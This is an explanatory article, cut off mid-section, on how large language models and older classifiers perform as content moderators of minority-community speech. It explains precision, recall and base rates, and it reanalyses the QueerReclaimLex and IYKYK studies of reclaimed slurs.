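# Large language models as content moderators: precision and recall on minority-community speech

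## How a language model moderates, and how its errors are counted

Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, hides, labels or leaves alone. Human reviewers have done much of this work. Machine-learning classifiers have helped since around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). Platforms are now handing more of the decisions to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can apply a written rule to a post without being trained on labelled examples of that rule.

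It is less clear how well a language model applies a moderation rule to minority speakers. Black, LGBTQ and disabled people are frequent targets of abuse online, and some of them use the same words as their abusers, either among themselves or in reply to abuse. A system may catch nearly all the abuse but also flag much of this harmless speech, or it may miss abuse that contains no slur. (Flagging a post means classifying it as harmful, whatever the platform then does with it.) Experiments have found both problems, and comparing their results requires knowing how the systems classify posts and how researchers count errors.

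### From a written policy to a verdict

An operator sets up a language model as a moderator by writing a prompt that contains the platform's policy, or sometimes just a definition of hate speech, followed by the post and an instruction to answer with a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". The model generates an answer, and ordinary software acts on it. Researchers call the task zero-shot when the prompt contains no worked examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a paper on this method, also describes prompts that include sample posts, some that break the policy and some that do not.

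A platform can change its moderation policy without changing the language model. If it decides to allow reclaimed slurs, someone edits a paragraph of the policy, and the model applies the new wording to the next post. With older classifiers, the same change could take months of retraining. At a 2025 conference that Bernard covered, Dave Willner described the old way of developing policy as "like designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". Willner was OpenAI's first head of trust and safety and has since co-founded a company that provides language-model moderation to platforms.

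Being able to edit a policy easily does not guarantee good decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a post's meaning depends on context, time and intention, and that moderators also need deliberation and appeals, which a policy in a prompt does not supply.

Some systems return a score instead of a label. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, produces one. The model is given a post and a policy and asked whether the post violates the policy. Like other language models, it assigns a probability to every possible next word before producing one. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so if "Yes" is four times as probable as "No", the score is 0.8. Chance and Chang count any score above a threshold of 0.5 as a flag. An operator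 who raises the threshold gets fewer wrongful flags but misses more abuse. If a system returns only a label, the operator has no threshold to adjust and can only reword the prompt.

### General-purpose models, guard models and trained classifiers

General-purpose models, such as Meta's Llama or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, can moderate content because they can follow almost any written instruction. They will also generate a reason for each moderation decision if the prompt asks for one.

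A guard model is a language model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Guard models vary in their output. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe or unsafe verdict and a category from a list of 14 hazards, including hate. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, answers three yes-or-no questions about an exchange with a chatbot: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Its developers built it mainly for such exchanges, so Chance and Chang had to treat each social media post as a request to get a verdict on it.

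Many guard models come with a fixed list of harms, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two that apply whatever policy the developer supplies. This makes them similar to a general-purpose model with a policy in its prompt. TechInformed reported that, according to OpenAI, a classifier trained on a large labelled set can still do better on some complex risks, and the models can be too slow and compute-intensive to run all the time.

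Older classifiers are built by having people label thousands of comments and training a smaller model to reproduce the labels. The model contains no written policy, so whatever rule the labellers had in mind is reflected only in their labels.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive, so platforms typically use one only for grey areas, such as sarcasm or complex harassment, that smaller and faster models handle badly. The posts that reach the large model therefore probably contain a far higher share of abuse than an ordinary feed.

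### Perspective's retirement

For most of the past decade, the standard tool was Perspective API, a trained classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and offered free. A website sent it a comment and got back scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as threat or identity attack. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. The paper also identifies 241 papers that used or studied it.

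Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it rules out direct help with migration. The makers of the forum software Discourse had offered a Perspective plugin. When a user in the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API* suggested switching to general language models instead, the reply was yes.

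The switch also lets whoever writes the policy prompt define harm, a decision Jigsaw used to make. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues complain that operators track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of Perspective. Two sites that run the same guard model may therefore enforce different rules, so an error rate from one may not hold for the other.

The largest platforms are making the same move with their own systems. In January 2025 Meta announced that language models would give a second opinion on some content. By June 2026 AI was doing half of the company's content review, and the share was due to grow by the end of the year, according to an Axios report relayed by Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) described the plan as rerouting requests for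 human review to language models. In October the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research into how platforms can use these models and still respect free expression. (The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions.)

In November, Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the AI systems often fail to understand nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's response that, in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more actual violations. Whether these figures answer the complaint depends on what Meta counts as a mistake and how many posts it measures mistakes against.

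### Four counts and the measures built on them

To score a moderation system, researchers have people label a set of posts as harmful or harmless, then compare the system's decisions with these reference labels. Each post falls into one of four categories, depending on its label and whether the system flagged it. The table gives the counts for an imaginary system that flags 90% of harmful posts and 20% of harmless ones, run on two sets of 10,000 posts. Half the posts are harmful in one set, and 5% in the other.

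| Count | What it contains | Half the posts harmful | 5% of posts harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | Harmful, flagged | 4,500 | 450 |
| False negatives (FN) | Harmful, missed | 500 | 50 |
| False positives (FP) | Harmless, flagged | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| True negatives (TN) | Harmless, left alone | 4,000 | 7,600 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful posts that the system flags, TP / (TP + FN).
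- The false-negative rate is the share of harmful posts that it misses, FN / (TP + FN), or one minus recall.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, TP / (TP + FP).
- The base rate is the share of all posts in the set that are harmful, (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

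In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call a high false-positive rate "over-moderation", which silences people, and a high false-negative rate "under-moderation", which leaves them exposed to abuse.

Recall depends only on the harmful posts and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones, so both stay the same in the two sets, at 90% and 20%. Precision is about 82% in the balanced set, where 4,500 of the 5,500 flags are right, but about 19% in the other set, where 450 of 2,350 are right. The system's error rates are the same, but the second set has nineteen harmless posts for every harmful one, so wrong flags far outnumber correct ones.

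The general formula takes one step. Let *b* be the base rate, *R* recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Of all the posts in a set, a share *bR* is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*)*F* is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, for the balanced set and 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or 0.19, for the set with a 5% base rate. To reach 80% precision at the 5% base rate while still catching 90% of the abuse, the operator would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 20% to about 1.2%.

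Perspective's scores had this problem because Jigsaw normalised them on a set that was half toxic and half not. As Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out, no real corpus resembles that mix. A score of 0.7 looks like a 70% chance that the comment is toxic. If that were exactly true on the balanced set, Bayes' theorem would put the chance at about 11% in a feed where 5% of comments are toxic, assuming the toxic and harmless comments otherwise resembled those in the set.

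F1 also depends on the base rate, because precision is one of its two components. The imaginary system has an F1 of 0.86 on the balanced set and 0.32 on the other. Even the higher figure should be compared with the F1 of a rule that flags every post. That rule has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, so its F1 on a balanced set is 0.67, and a model that scores 0.70 there is only slightly better. F1 also gives no direct credit for leaving harmless posts alone, because its formula doesn't include true negatives. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does give this credit, but can give too much of it when most posts are harmless. At a base rate of 5%, a rule that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, while the imaginary system is right 80.5% of the time.

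Comparisons of precision between communities can mislead in the same way. Suppose a system has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% in two communities, but 20% of posts are harmful in one and 5% in the other. Its precision is 53% in the first and 19% in the second, although a harmless post is equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either. A gap in precision is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment, and the false-positive rate is the figure that matters for people whose posts are harmless.

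In Meta's reply to the Guardian, finding 10% more violations is a gain in recall over human reviewers. The 13% drop in mistakes "when enforcing" probably means that a smaller share of removals were wrongful, which would be a gain in precision, though the wording is ambiguous. Both figures are averages over everyone who posts, so the false-positive rate for a small community could double with little effect on either.

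### Who is speaking, and who is spoken about

Researchers who report "bias" in a moderation system may mean either of two things. Some study the speaker group, the community a post comes from. They compare how often the system flags harmless posts by, say, Black and white users. Others study the target group, the community a post is about. They might swap the group named in an otherwise fixed sentence, or measure how much of the hate against each group the system misses. A Black user's tweet about last night's game has a speaker group but no target group. An insult against Muslims has a target group, and tests for this kind of bias usually ignore who wrote it.

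A system can fail the same people both when they speak and when others speak about them. According to earlier work collected by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, Perspective flagged too much LGBTQ content and African American English, and also missed hate directed at marginalised groups. Averaging the two kinds of error could make such a system look balanced. Sometimes speakers mention their own group, as in "I am a gay man". In Jigsaw's early evaluations, Perspective scored sentences like this as toxic merely because they named an identity.

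Much of the harmless speech in dispute contains words or features that a classifier associates with abuse. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use without contempt, for example to express pride or camaraderie. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and researchers found early on that classifiers tended to link its features with hate speech. Counterspeech answers or condemns hate speech and often quotes it, so it often contains abusive words that its author rejects. Implicit hate speech poses the opposite problem because it conveys hate through stereotypes, irony or coded phrasing and may contain no offensive words.

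In an early study, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers drew on linguists' work on "mock impoliteness", insults that members of a group trade to bond and, among queer people, to practice coping with hostility from outside. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) repeats one of the study's examples, a tweet by the drag queen Darienne Lake: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." The 2021 study compared tweets like this with racist tweets by white supremacists that had received low toxicity scores.

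Ranking accounts by toxicity does not give an error rate, because the share of the drag queens' harmless tweets that a platform would have flagged depends on the threshold. Jigsaw also built Perspective to detect rudeness, and a calmly worded racist tweet need not be rude, so part of the result comes from using the tool for a task it was not built for. Díaz and colleagues observe that a human annotator who saw the drag queens' tweets without context might also be unable to tell them from genuine rudeness. If such annotators had supplied the reference labels, a flag on Lake's congratulations could have been counted as a true positive.

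## Reclaimed LGBTQ slurs: the QueerReclaimLex experiment

The study of drag queens' tweets gave no error rate because nobody had labelled which tweets were harmful. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built QueerReclaimLex, a dataset of short posts containing LGBTQ slurs, and recruited transgender and non-binary annotators to label which posts were harmful. The annotators judged each post twice, once as if a member of the slurred group had written it and once as if an outsider had. The researchers then tested three language models and two older classifiers against both sets of labels.

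The language models caught most of the harmful posts attributed to the in-group but also wrongly flagged many harmless ones. The published scores are a poor guide to how many harmless posts were flagged, because the scores depend heavily on the share of posts labeled harmful, which differs greatly between the two sets of labels.

### From tweets to labelled posts

The researchers created the posts from a collection of 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people whose Twitter profiles listed non-binary pronouns. They looked for tweets that used a slur in a possibly non-derogatory way and that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. (Detoxify is a free classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released for a series of competitions.) They then replaced the slur in each tweet with a blank, which gave them 109 templates. One of the original tweets reads "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker".

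The researchers filled each blank with eight words in turn: "queer", "fag", "dyke", "tranny", "femboy", "sissy", "shemale" and "transvestite". If every template took every word, this produced 872 posts. The design allows comparisons between versions of a sentence that differ only in the slur, but nobody ever wrote most of these posts.

Six annotators, recruited through the organisation Queer in AI, labelled the posts, two to a post. Four answered a survey about themselves. All four were aged 25 to 34 and identified with the word "queer", two with "dyke", two with "fag" and one with "tranny". Some labels for what an in-group member might write therefore probably came from people who don't identify with the slur in the post.

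Dorn and colleagues gave the annotators a written definition of harm with eleven criteria. Nine apply only if the author is an outsider, such as using a slur pejoratively, attacking a minority or spreading negative stereotypes about one. The other two, causing someone reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism, apply to any author. The annotators marked a post 1 if it was harmful, 0 if not and 0.5 if they were uncertain.

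They judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the in-group and 82.4% harmful if not. If both figures cover the same posts, about two-thirds of the posts go from harmless to harmful when only the author changes.

The annotators' other labels help explain these judgements. In-group posts were judged harmful more often when the author applied the slur to someone else or to a group, and never when the author recalled someone using it. For outsiders, the annotators were more lenient towards posts that recalled, quoted or discussed a slur, or that answered someone else's abuse. They agreed on 83% of posts when they assumed the author was in-group and on 69.5% when they assumed the author was an outsider.

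### Five systems and three prompts

The two classifiers in the test were Detoxify and Perspective. The language models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral. Each language model returned a harm score between 0 and 1, under three prompts:

- The plain prompt contained the annotators' definition of harm, an explanation of "ingroup" and "outgroup", and the post. It did not state who had written the post.
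- The identity prompt added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post."
- The reasoning prompt also added four worked examples, each with an author's identity, a post, a harm score and an explanation. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which demonstrates step-by-step reasoning for the model to imitate.

One worked example was a post about a customer who refused to pay for coffee because a "transvestite" was serving her. Its harm score was 0, with the explanation that a trans person does no harm by describing a time when someone called them a slur.

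The table gives the published precision (P), recall (R) and F1 for both assumed authors. The last row gives the always-flag baseline, which was calculated from the shares of harmful posts and is not in the paper.

| System | Prompt | In-group P | In-group R | In-group F1 | Out-group P | Out-group R | Out-group F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | none | .15 | .66 | .25 | .78 | .47 | .59 |
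| Perspective | none | .23 | .55 | .33 | .80 | .28 | .41 |
| GPT-3.5 | plain | .18 | .97 | .31 | .84 | .64 | .72 |
| GPT-3.5 | identity | .24 | .92 | .39 | .83 | .80 | .81 |
| GPT-3.5 | reasoning | .31 | .90 | .47 | .87 | .53 | .66 |
| Llama 2 | plain | .19 | .90 | .31 | .82 | .54 | .65 |
| Llama 2 | identity | .18 | .92 | .30 | .79 | .80 | .80 |
| Llama 2 | reasoning | .40 | .78 | .53 | .81 | .81 | .81 |
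| Mistral | plain | .24 | .65 | .36 | .81 | .32 | .46 |
| Mistral | identity | .31 | .42 | .36 | .80 | .20 | .32 |
| Mistral | reasoning | .32 | .28 | .30 | .80 | .49 | .61 |
| Always flag | calculated | .16 | 1.00 | .27 | .82 | 1.00 | .90 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful in-group posts, but only 18% of the in-group posts it flagged were harmful. On out-group posts, its precision was much higher, at 84%, and its recall was lower, at 64%. The other two models showed the same pattern. Dorn and colleagues concluded that language models "seem to implicitly assume that all online speakers communicate as outgroup members".

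However, the plain prompt gave the models no information about the author beyond any clues in the post. The in-group and out-group columns therefore score the same kind of verdict against two different answer keys. Since the keys differ on about two-thirds of the posts, a system given only the text cannot do well on both. The plain-prompt results are still relevant to platforms, which often don't know whether an author belongs to the group a slur refers to. But only the other two prompts test whether a model can use the author's identity when given it.

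### What the scores mean at these base rates

A rule that flags every post has an F1 of .27 on the in-group labels and .90 on the out-group labels, only because the base rates differ. GPT-3.5 scored .31 on in-group posts, slightly above this baseline, and .72 on out-group posts, well below it, so the gap between its scores is not evidence that it judges out-group posts better. No system reached .90 on out-group posts under any prompt.

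Dorn and colleagues published no false-positive rates, although they describe those for in-group posts as high. The rates in the rest of this section are calculated from the published precision, recall and base rate. Rearranging the formula for precision, with *P* for precision, *R* for recall and *b* for the base rate, gives:

false-positive rate = *bR*(1 − *P*) / ((1 − *b*)*P*)

In a set of 1,000 in-group posts, 155 would be harmful, and GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt would flag about 150 of them. If those make up 18% of its flags, it would flag about 835 posts in all, including about 685 of the 845 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 81%. The same calculation gives about 70% for Llama 2 and 38% for Mistral. The main finding therefore also holds when measured by false-positive rate, at least for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which flagged most of the harmless in-group posts.

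The new rates also show that the prompts helped GPT-3.5 more than the increase in F1 from .31 to .47 suggests. Stating that the author belonged to the in-group cut the model's false-positive rate from 81% to 53%, and the reasoning prompt cut it to 37%. Recall fell only from .97 to .90. Llama 2 gained nothing from the identity sentence alone, but with the reasoning prompt its false-positive rate fell to about 21%, and it still caught 78% of the harmful posts. The reasoning prompt added examples and explanations together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

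Mistral's false-positive rate also fell, from 38% to 17% and then to 11%. But its recall fell from .65 to .42 and then to .28, so the added context mainly made it flag less text, harmful or not.

In their discussion, Dorn and colleagues write that F1 fell by 19.8% on average when the prompt identified the author as an in-group member, but their results table does not show this. With the identity prompt instead of the plain one, in-group F1 rose from .31 to .39 for GPT-3.5, fell from .31 to .30 for Llama 2 and stayed at .36 for Mistral.

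The out-group results look worse after the same check. When 82.4% of posts are harmful, a system that flags posts at random has a precision of about .82. Only GPT-3.5 did better than that, with .83 to .87 depending on the prompt. The other systems matched the random baseline or fell slightly below it, so their flags were almost no evidence that an outsider's post was harmful.

The identity prompt raised Llama 2's out-group F1 from .65 to .80 and GPT-3.5's from .72 to .81. Recall rose and precision fell slightly for both models, so they flagged more harmless posts as well as more harmful ones. The implied false-positive rate on out-group posts rose from 57% to 77% for GPT-3.5 and from 55% to nearly 100% for Llama 2, though these rates are imprecise because only about 113 of the out-group posts were harmless. Dorn and colleagues interpret the higher F1 scores as the models getting better at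 identifying toxic posts, but the scores rose because the models flagged more posts in a set where most were harmful.

### Posts that show who wrote them

Some posts make the author's identity clear. One template includes the phrase "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" places the author in the group the slur refers to. The researchers separately scored the systems on 464 posts that both annotators had marked as implying an in-group author. No system's F1 exceeded .24, and according to the paper's abstract, performance was poorest on these posts.

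The published recall values include .93, .87, .80, .73, .60, .47, .40 and .33, which are all rounded multiples of 1/15, so the 464 posts almost certainly included 15 harmful ones. That is 3.2% of the set, compared with 15.5% of the in-group posts overall. A rule that flagged all 464 posts would have an F1 of .06.

The next table lists the published scores for these posts with the false-positive rates they imply. The last column gives the implied rates for all in-group posts.

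| System | Prompt | P | R | F1 | Implied false-positive rate, clear in-group posts | Implied false-positive rate, all in-group posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | none | .04 | .60 | .08 | 48% | 69% |
| Perspective | none | .08 | .47 | .13 | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | plain | .05 | .93 | .10 | 59% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | identity | .07 | .80 | .13 | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | reasoning | .10 | .73 | .23 | 22% | 37% |
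| Llama 2 | plain | .06 | .87 | .11 | 45% | 70% |
| Llama 2 | identity | .06 | .87 | .11 | 45% | 77% |
| Llama 2 | reasoning | .14 | .73 | .23 | 15% | 21% |
| Mistral | plain | .08 | .73 | .15 | 28% | 38% |
| Mistral | identity | .11 | .40 | .17 | 11% | 17% |
| Mistral | reasoning | .19 | .33 | .24 | 5% | 11% |

(The entry for GPT-3.5 with the reasoning prompt contains an error. A precision of .10 and a recall of .73 give an F1 of .18, not .23. If the F1 is right and the precision should be .14, the false-positive rate is 15%.)

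GPT-3.5's precision with the plain prompt fell from .18 on all in-group posts to .05 on the clear in-group posts, even though it wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless posts, about 59% instead of 81%. The implied false-positive rate fell for every system and prompt. Precision dropped because the clear in-group posts included about thirty harmless posts for every harmful one, compared with between five and six among all in-group posts.

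The claim that the systems do worst on these posts therefore holds for F1 but not for the rate at which they flag harmless speech. The change in recall is also too small to support the claim, since a single post moves recall by almost seven percentage points. The figures also weaken the paper's conclusion that the models fail to use signs of in-group authorship. The models may have used these signs to some extent, or the posts with them may be milder. Either way, GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt still flagged more than half of the harmless posts whose authors had made their identity clear.

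*Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024), an article published by the researchers' university, made the F1 figure more misleading by treating it as the share of correct verdicts. It reported that in some cases the models were "right less than 24% of the time". Mistral, with an F1 of .24, was right on about 93% of the 464 posts, although it missed ten of the 15 harmful ones. Even GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt, which had the highest false-positive rate, was right on about 42%.

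All the implied rates for in-group posts as a whole depend on the 15.5% base rate, which is open to some doubt because of how Dorn and colleagues handled uncertain labels. They removed 88 posts that one annotator had marked 0 and the other 1, but that does not account for the drop from 872 possible posts to the 752 scored with in-group labels and the 641 scored with out-group labels. They probably also left out posts whose label remained uncertain, which were more common when the assumed author was an out-group member. They do not explain how the 0.5 labels entered the scoring, or what harm score a model had to give for a post to count as flagged.

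The published figures are also not fully consistent. At a base rate of 15.5% harmful posts, Llama 2 with the identity prompt would have wrongly flagged about 490 of the 752 in-group posts. Its scores on the 464 clear in-group posts imply about 204 of these errors. The other 286 would have to come from the remaining posts, but only about 186 of those would be harmless. Either some of the 464 posts were not among the 752, or fewer than about 14% of the 752 were harmful.

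If the base rate were 14%, GPT-3.5's false-positive rate with the plain prompt would be roughly 70% instead of 81%. The other in-group rates would fall by the same proportion, so the comparisons between prompts would hold. The comparison with the clear in-group posts would reverse for GPT-3.5 only if the base rate were below about 12%.

### How much depends on the slur

Dorn and colleagues suspected that the systems were reacting to particular words. Because each template appears with different slurs, they could measure how far a model's harm score depends on which slur fills the blank. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the score from the slur alone:

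score = constant + the coefficient of the slur in the post + error

The regression considers only which slur a sentence contains. One slur is the baseline and has no coefficient of its own. R² is therefore the share of the variation in scores that the choice of slur accounts for.

The annotators' judgements barely depended on which slur a post contained (R² was at most .05). The language models' scores depended on it more, with an R² of at least .19 for all three under the plain prompt. The models gave their highest average scores to posts with "fag", "shemale" and "tranny". R² fell when the prompt stated the author's identity and fell again with the worked examples.

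Dorn and colleagues take the decline as a sign that context helps the models understand the setting in which someone uses a slur. That fits the results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with the reasoning prompt, but lower reliance on the slur does not necessarily mean better judgement. R² would also fall if a model's scores became more erratic. Mistral's in-group F1 was lowest with the reasoning prompt, even though the choice of slur mattered less there than with the plain prompt.

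Every post contains a slur, so the regression can only compare slurs with one another. It cannot show how much the presence of a slur raises a model's score. The researchers plan to run the same templates with neutral words such as "gay", which would measure that directly.

### Limits and later tests

The researchers' choice of tweets probably raised the false-positive rates. They kept only tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, so the dataset consists of posts that had already misled one classifier or looked likely to. This makes the test particularly unfair to Detoxify, whose in-group F1 of .25 is below the always-flag baseline. It is also unfair to the language models to the extent that the same surface features mislead them. A false-positive rate of 70% or 80% on these posts is therefore not an estimate of the rate for reclaimed slurs in general.

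The out-group results have a different weakness, which is that the templates came from non-binary users and the annotators only imagined that an outsider had written them. People who attack queer users may write quite differently, so recall on these posts is weak evidence of how much real abuse a system would catch.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the 752 in-group posts are variations on at most 109 sentences. The 15 harmful posts among those with clear in-group signs could come from as few as two templates. Two annotators per post is few for a question on which members of the community disagree, and excluding the posts with the sharpest disagreements made the test easier.

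The language models date from 2023, and two later papers that use the dataset or its results do not report ordinary error rates for newer models. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models by putting a post and its label among the examples in a prompt, then asking the model to classify the same post. The model only had to copy the label, so a failure suggests that the label conflicts strongly with what the model would otherwise answer. The researchers used either the in-group or the out-group labels but never mentioned authorship in the prompt.

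The models were noticeably worse at reproducing the in-group labels. The test used a balanced set of 84 posts on which both annotators had agreed, so base rates are unlikely to explain the gap. The more capable models accepted more of the in-group labels as the number of examples grew, which suggests that they could infer the in-group standard without being told it. But the prompt contained the answer, so the test cannot show how often these models would wrongly flag a new post.

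Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, compared Detoxify's results on QueerReclaimLex with its results on their own collection of queer slang. Detoxify had an F1 of .65 on their 790 examples, half of them harmful, against .25 on QueerReclaimLex's in-group labels and .59 on its out-group labels. They concluded that classifiers are more likely to get reclaimed slurs wrong than other queer slang. The F1 scores are poor evidence for this, because flagging every example would give an F1 of .67 on their collection, .27 on the in-group labels and .90 on the out-group labels.

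The false-positive rates support the conclusion better. Detoxify's precision of .80 and recall of .55 on the 790 examples imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, compared with about 69% of the harmless in-group posts in QueerReclaimLex. Part of that gap must come from using Detoxify to select the QueerReclaimLex tweets. Veloso and colleagues also ran two other classifiers on 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 8% and 31% of the sentences. They did not test any general-purpose language model as a moderator. Chance and Chang tested newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, but on a different collection of reclaimed slurs.

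## Three reclaimed slurs, eight moderation systems

Chance and Chang used posts from IYKYK ("if you know, you know"), a corpus described in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026). It contains 100 posts for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (the anti-gay slur) and the b-word ("bitch"). Black people, LGBTQ people and women judged the posts, and they often disagreed with other members of their own community.

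Chance and Chang then ran eight language-model systems on the same posts. They found that the systems' verdicts matched the annotators' majority view little better than chance, and that one system flagged every reclaimed use of a slur. The audit is good evidence that some systems flag reclaimed speech heavily, but much weaker evidence about how well they distinguish between posts, because the annotators' disagreements limit the score any system could reach.

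### The IYKYK corpus

Of the 300 posts, 146 are tweets and 141 come from DynaHate, a dataset of sentences that people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. The remaining 13 come from two other research datasets. Tweets make up 66 of the f-word posts but 28 of the b-word posts, so differences in results between slurs may be partly due to where the posts came from.

Chance and colleagues recruited 21 annotators through the research networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Six people labelled the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts. The researchers asked them to answer from their lived experience, not as representatives of a community. The annotators had no training for the task.

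For each post, the annotators assumed the author was in-group and chose one of three readings of the slur: pride in belonging to the group, camaraderie among its members, or neither. They also marked whether the use was derogatory, whom it targeted, and its context, such as a quotation or sarcasm. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, once assuming an in-group author and once assuming an outsider.

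The table summarises the answers on reporting. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, excluding blank answers. The last four columns are explained below.

| Slur | Would report, in-group author | Would report, out-group author | Alpha, in-group | Alpha, out-group | Gap from Perspective, in-group | Gap from Perspective, out-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 29% | 56% | .17 | .24 | .31 | .30 |
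| B-word | 41% | 56% | .20 | .25 | .18 | .22 |
| N-word | 24% | 54% | .17 | −.06 | .42 | .14 |

Across all three slurs, the IYKYK annotators favoured reporting in 32% of answers when they imagined an in-group author and 56% when they imagined an outsider. In QueerReclaimLex, the equivalent figures were 15.5% and 82.4%. Authorship mattered in both, but the IYKYK annotators would still have left up nearly half of the posts when they imagined an outsider had written them.

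### Disagreement within communities

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how often two annotators give different answers about the same post. Expected disagreement is how often two answers would differ if someone shuffled all the answers among the posts. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. Researchers usually want at least .80 before they rely on a set of labels. No question in IYKYK scored above .33 for any slur.

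For n-word posts with an assumed in-group author, about 24% of the answers favoured reporting, so two answers picked at random would agree about 63% of the time (1 − 2 × .24 × .76). The alpha of .17 means that two annotators of the same post actually agreed about 70% of the time. When the author was assumed to be an outsider, they agreed only about 47% of the time, slightly less than chance.

Agreement was even lower on whether an in-group author would be reclaiming the slur. When Chance and colleagues merged pride and camaraderie into a single "reclaimed" answer, alpha was .21 for the b-word, .10 for the f-word and −.03 for the n-word. Annotators were unanimous on only 11% to 13% of posts.

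Some disagreements came from missing context. One tweet said that women "want a lemonade moment so bad", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé's album and another found nonsensical. In a few f-word posts the word was British slang for cigarettes, and at least one b-word post was about a dog.

Chance and colleagues also interviewed seven of the annotators. Their accounts suggest that more context would not have settled every case. A trans interviewee saw the f-word as the language of cisgender gay men and so did not reclaim it. The study counted this person as in-group, though they considered themselves out-group for that word. Both b-word interviewees had grown up hearing the word mainly as misogyny and encountered its reclaimed uses later, through college, social media and friends. An n-word interviewee distinguished the ending "-a", which Black speakers more often reclaim, from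 "-er", which more strongly signals malice.

### Perspective's scores and the assumed author

Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's scores for identity attacks. For each post, they treated the score as a probability and measured how far it was from the share of annotators who would report the post. The average gap was .30 when annotators assumed an in-group author and .22 when they assumed an outsider. Perspective's scores were therefore closer to the annotators' answers under the outsider assumption, although Perspective received only the text.

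The n-word accounts for most of this difference, with gaps of .42 and .14. The two gaps were almost equal for the f-word, and the in-group gap was smaller for the b-word. Chance and colleagues connect the b-word result to how widely people of all genders now use the word.

Perspective's .14 gap is small, but a tool that gave every post the same score could have done almost as well. Annotators were split fairly evenly on most n-word posts by supposed outsiders, so a score of .54 for every one would have produced a gap of roughly .15, going by the published shares and alpha. The figures do show that Perspective scored the n-word too high for in-group use. It gave no n-word post less than .40, while only 24% of annotators' answers favoured reporting an in-group author.

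### Why the QueerReclaimLex annotators agreed more

Dorn and colleagues reported much higher agreement: a Cohen's kappa of .80 for in-group authors and .60 for outsiders. Kappa also corrects for chance, on a similar scale:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

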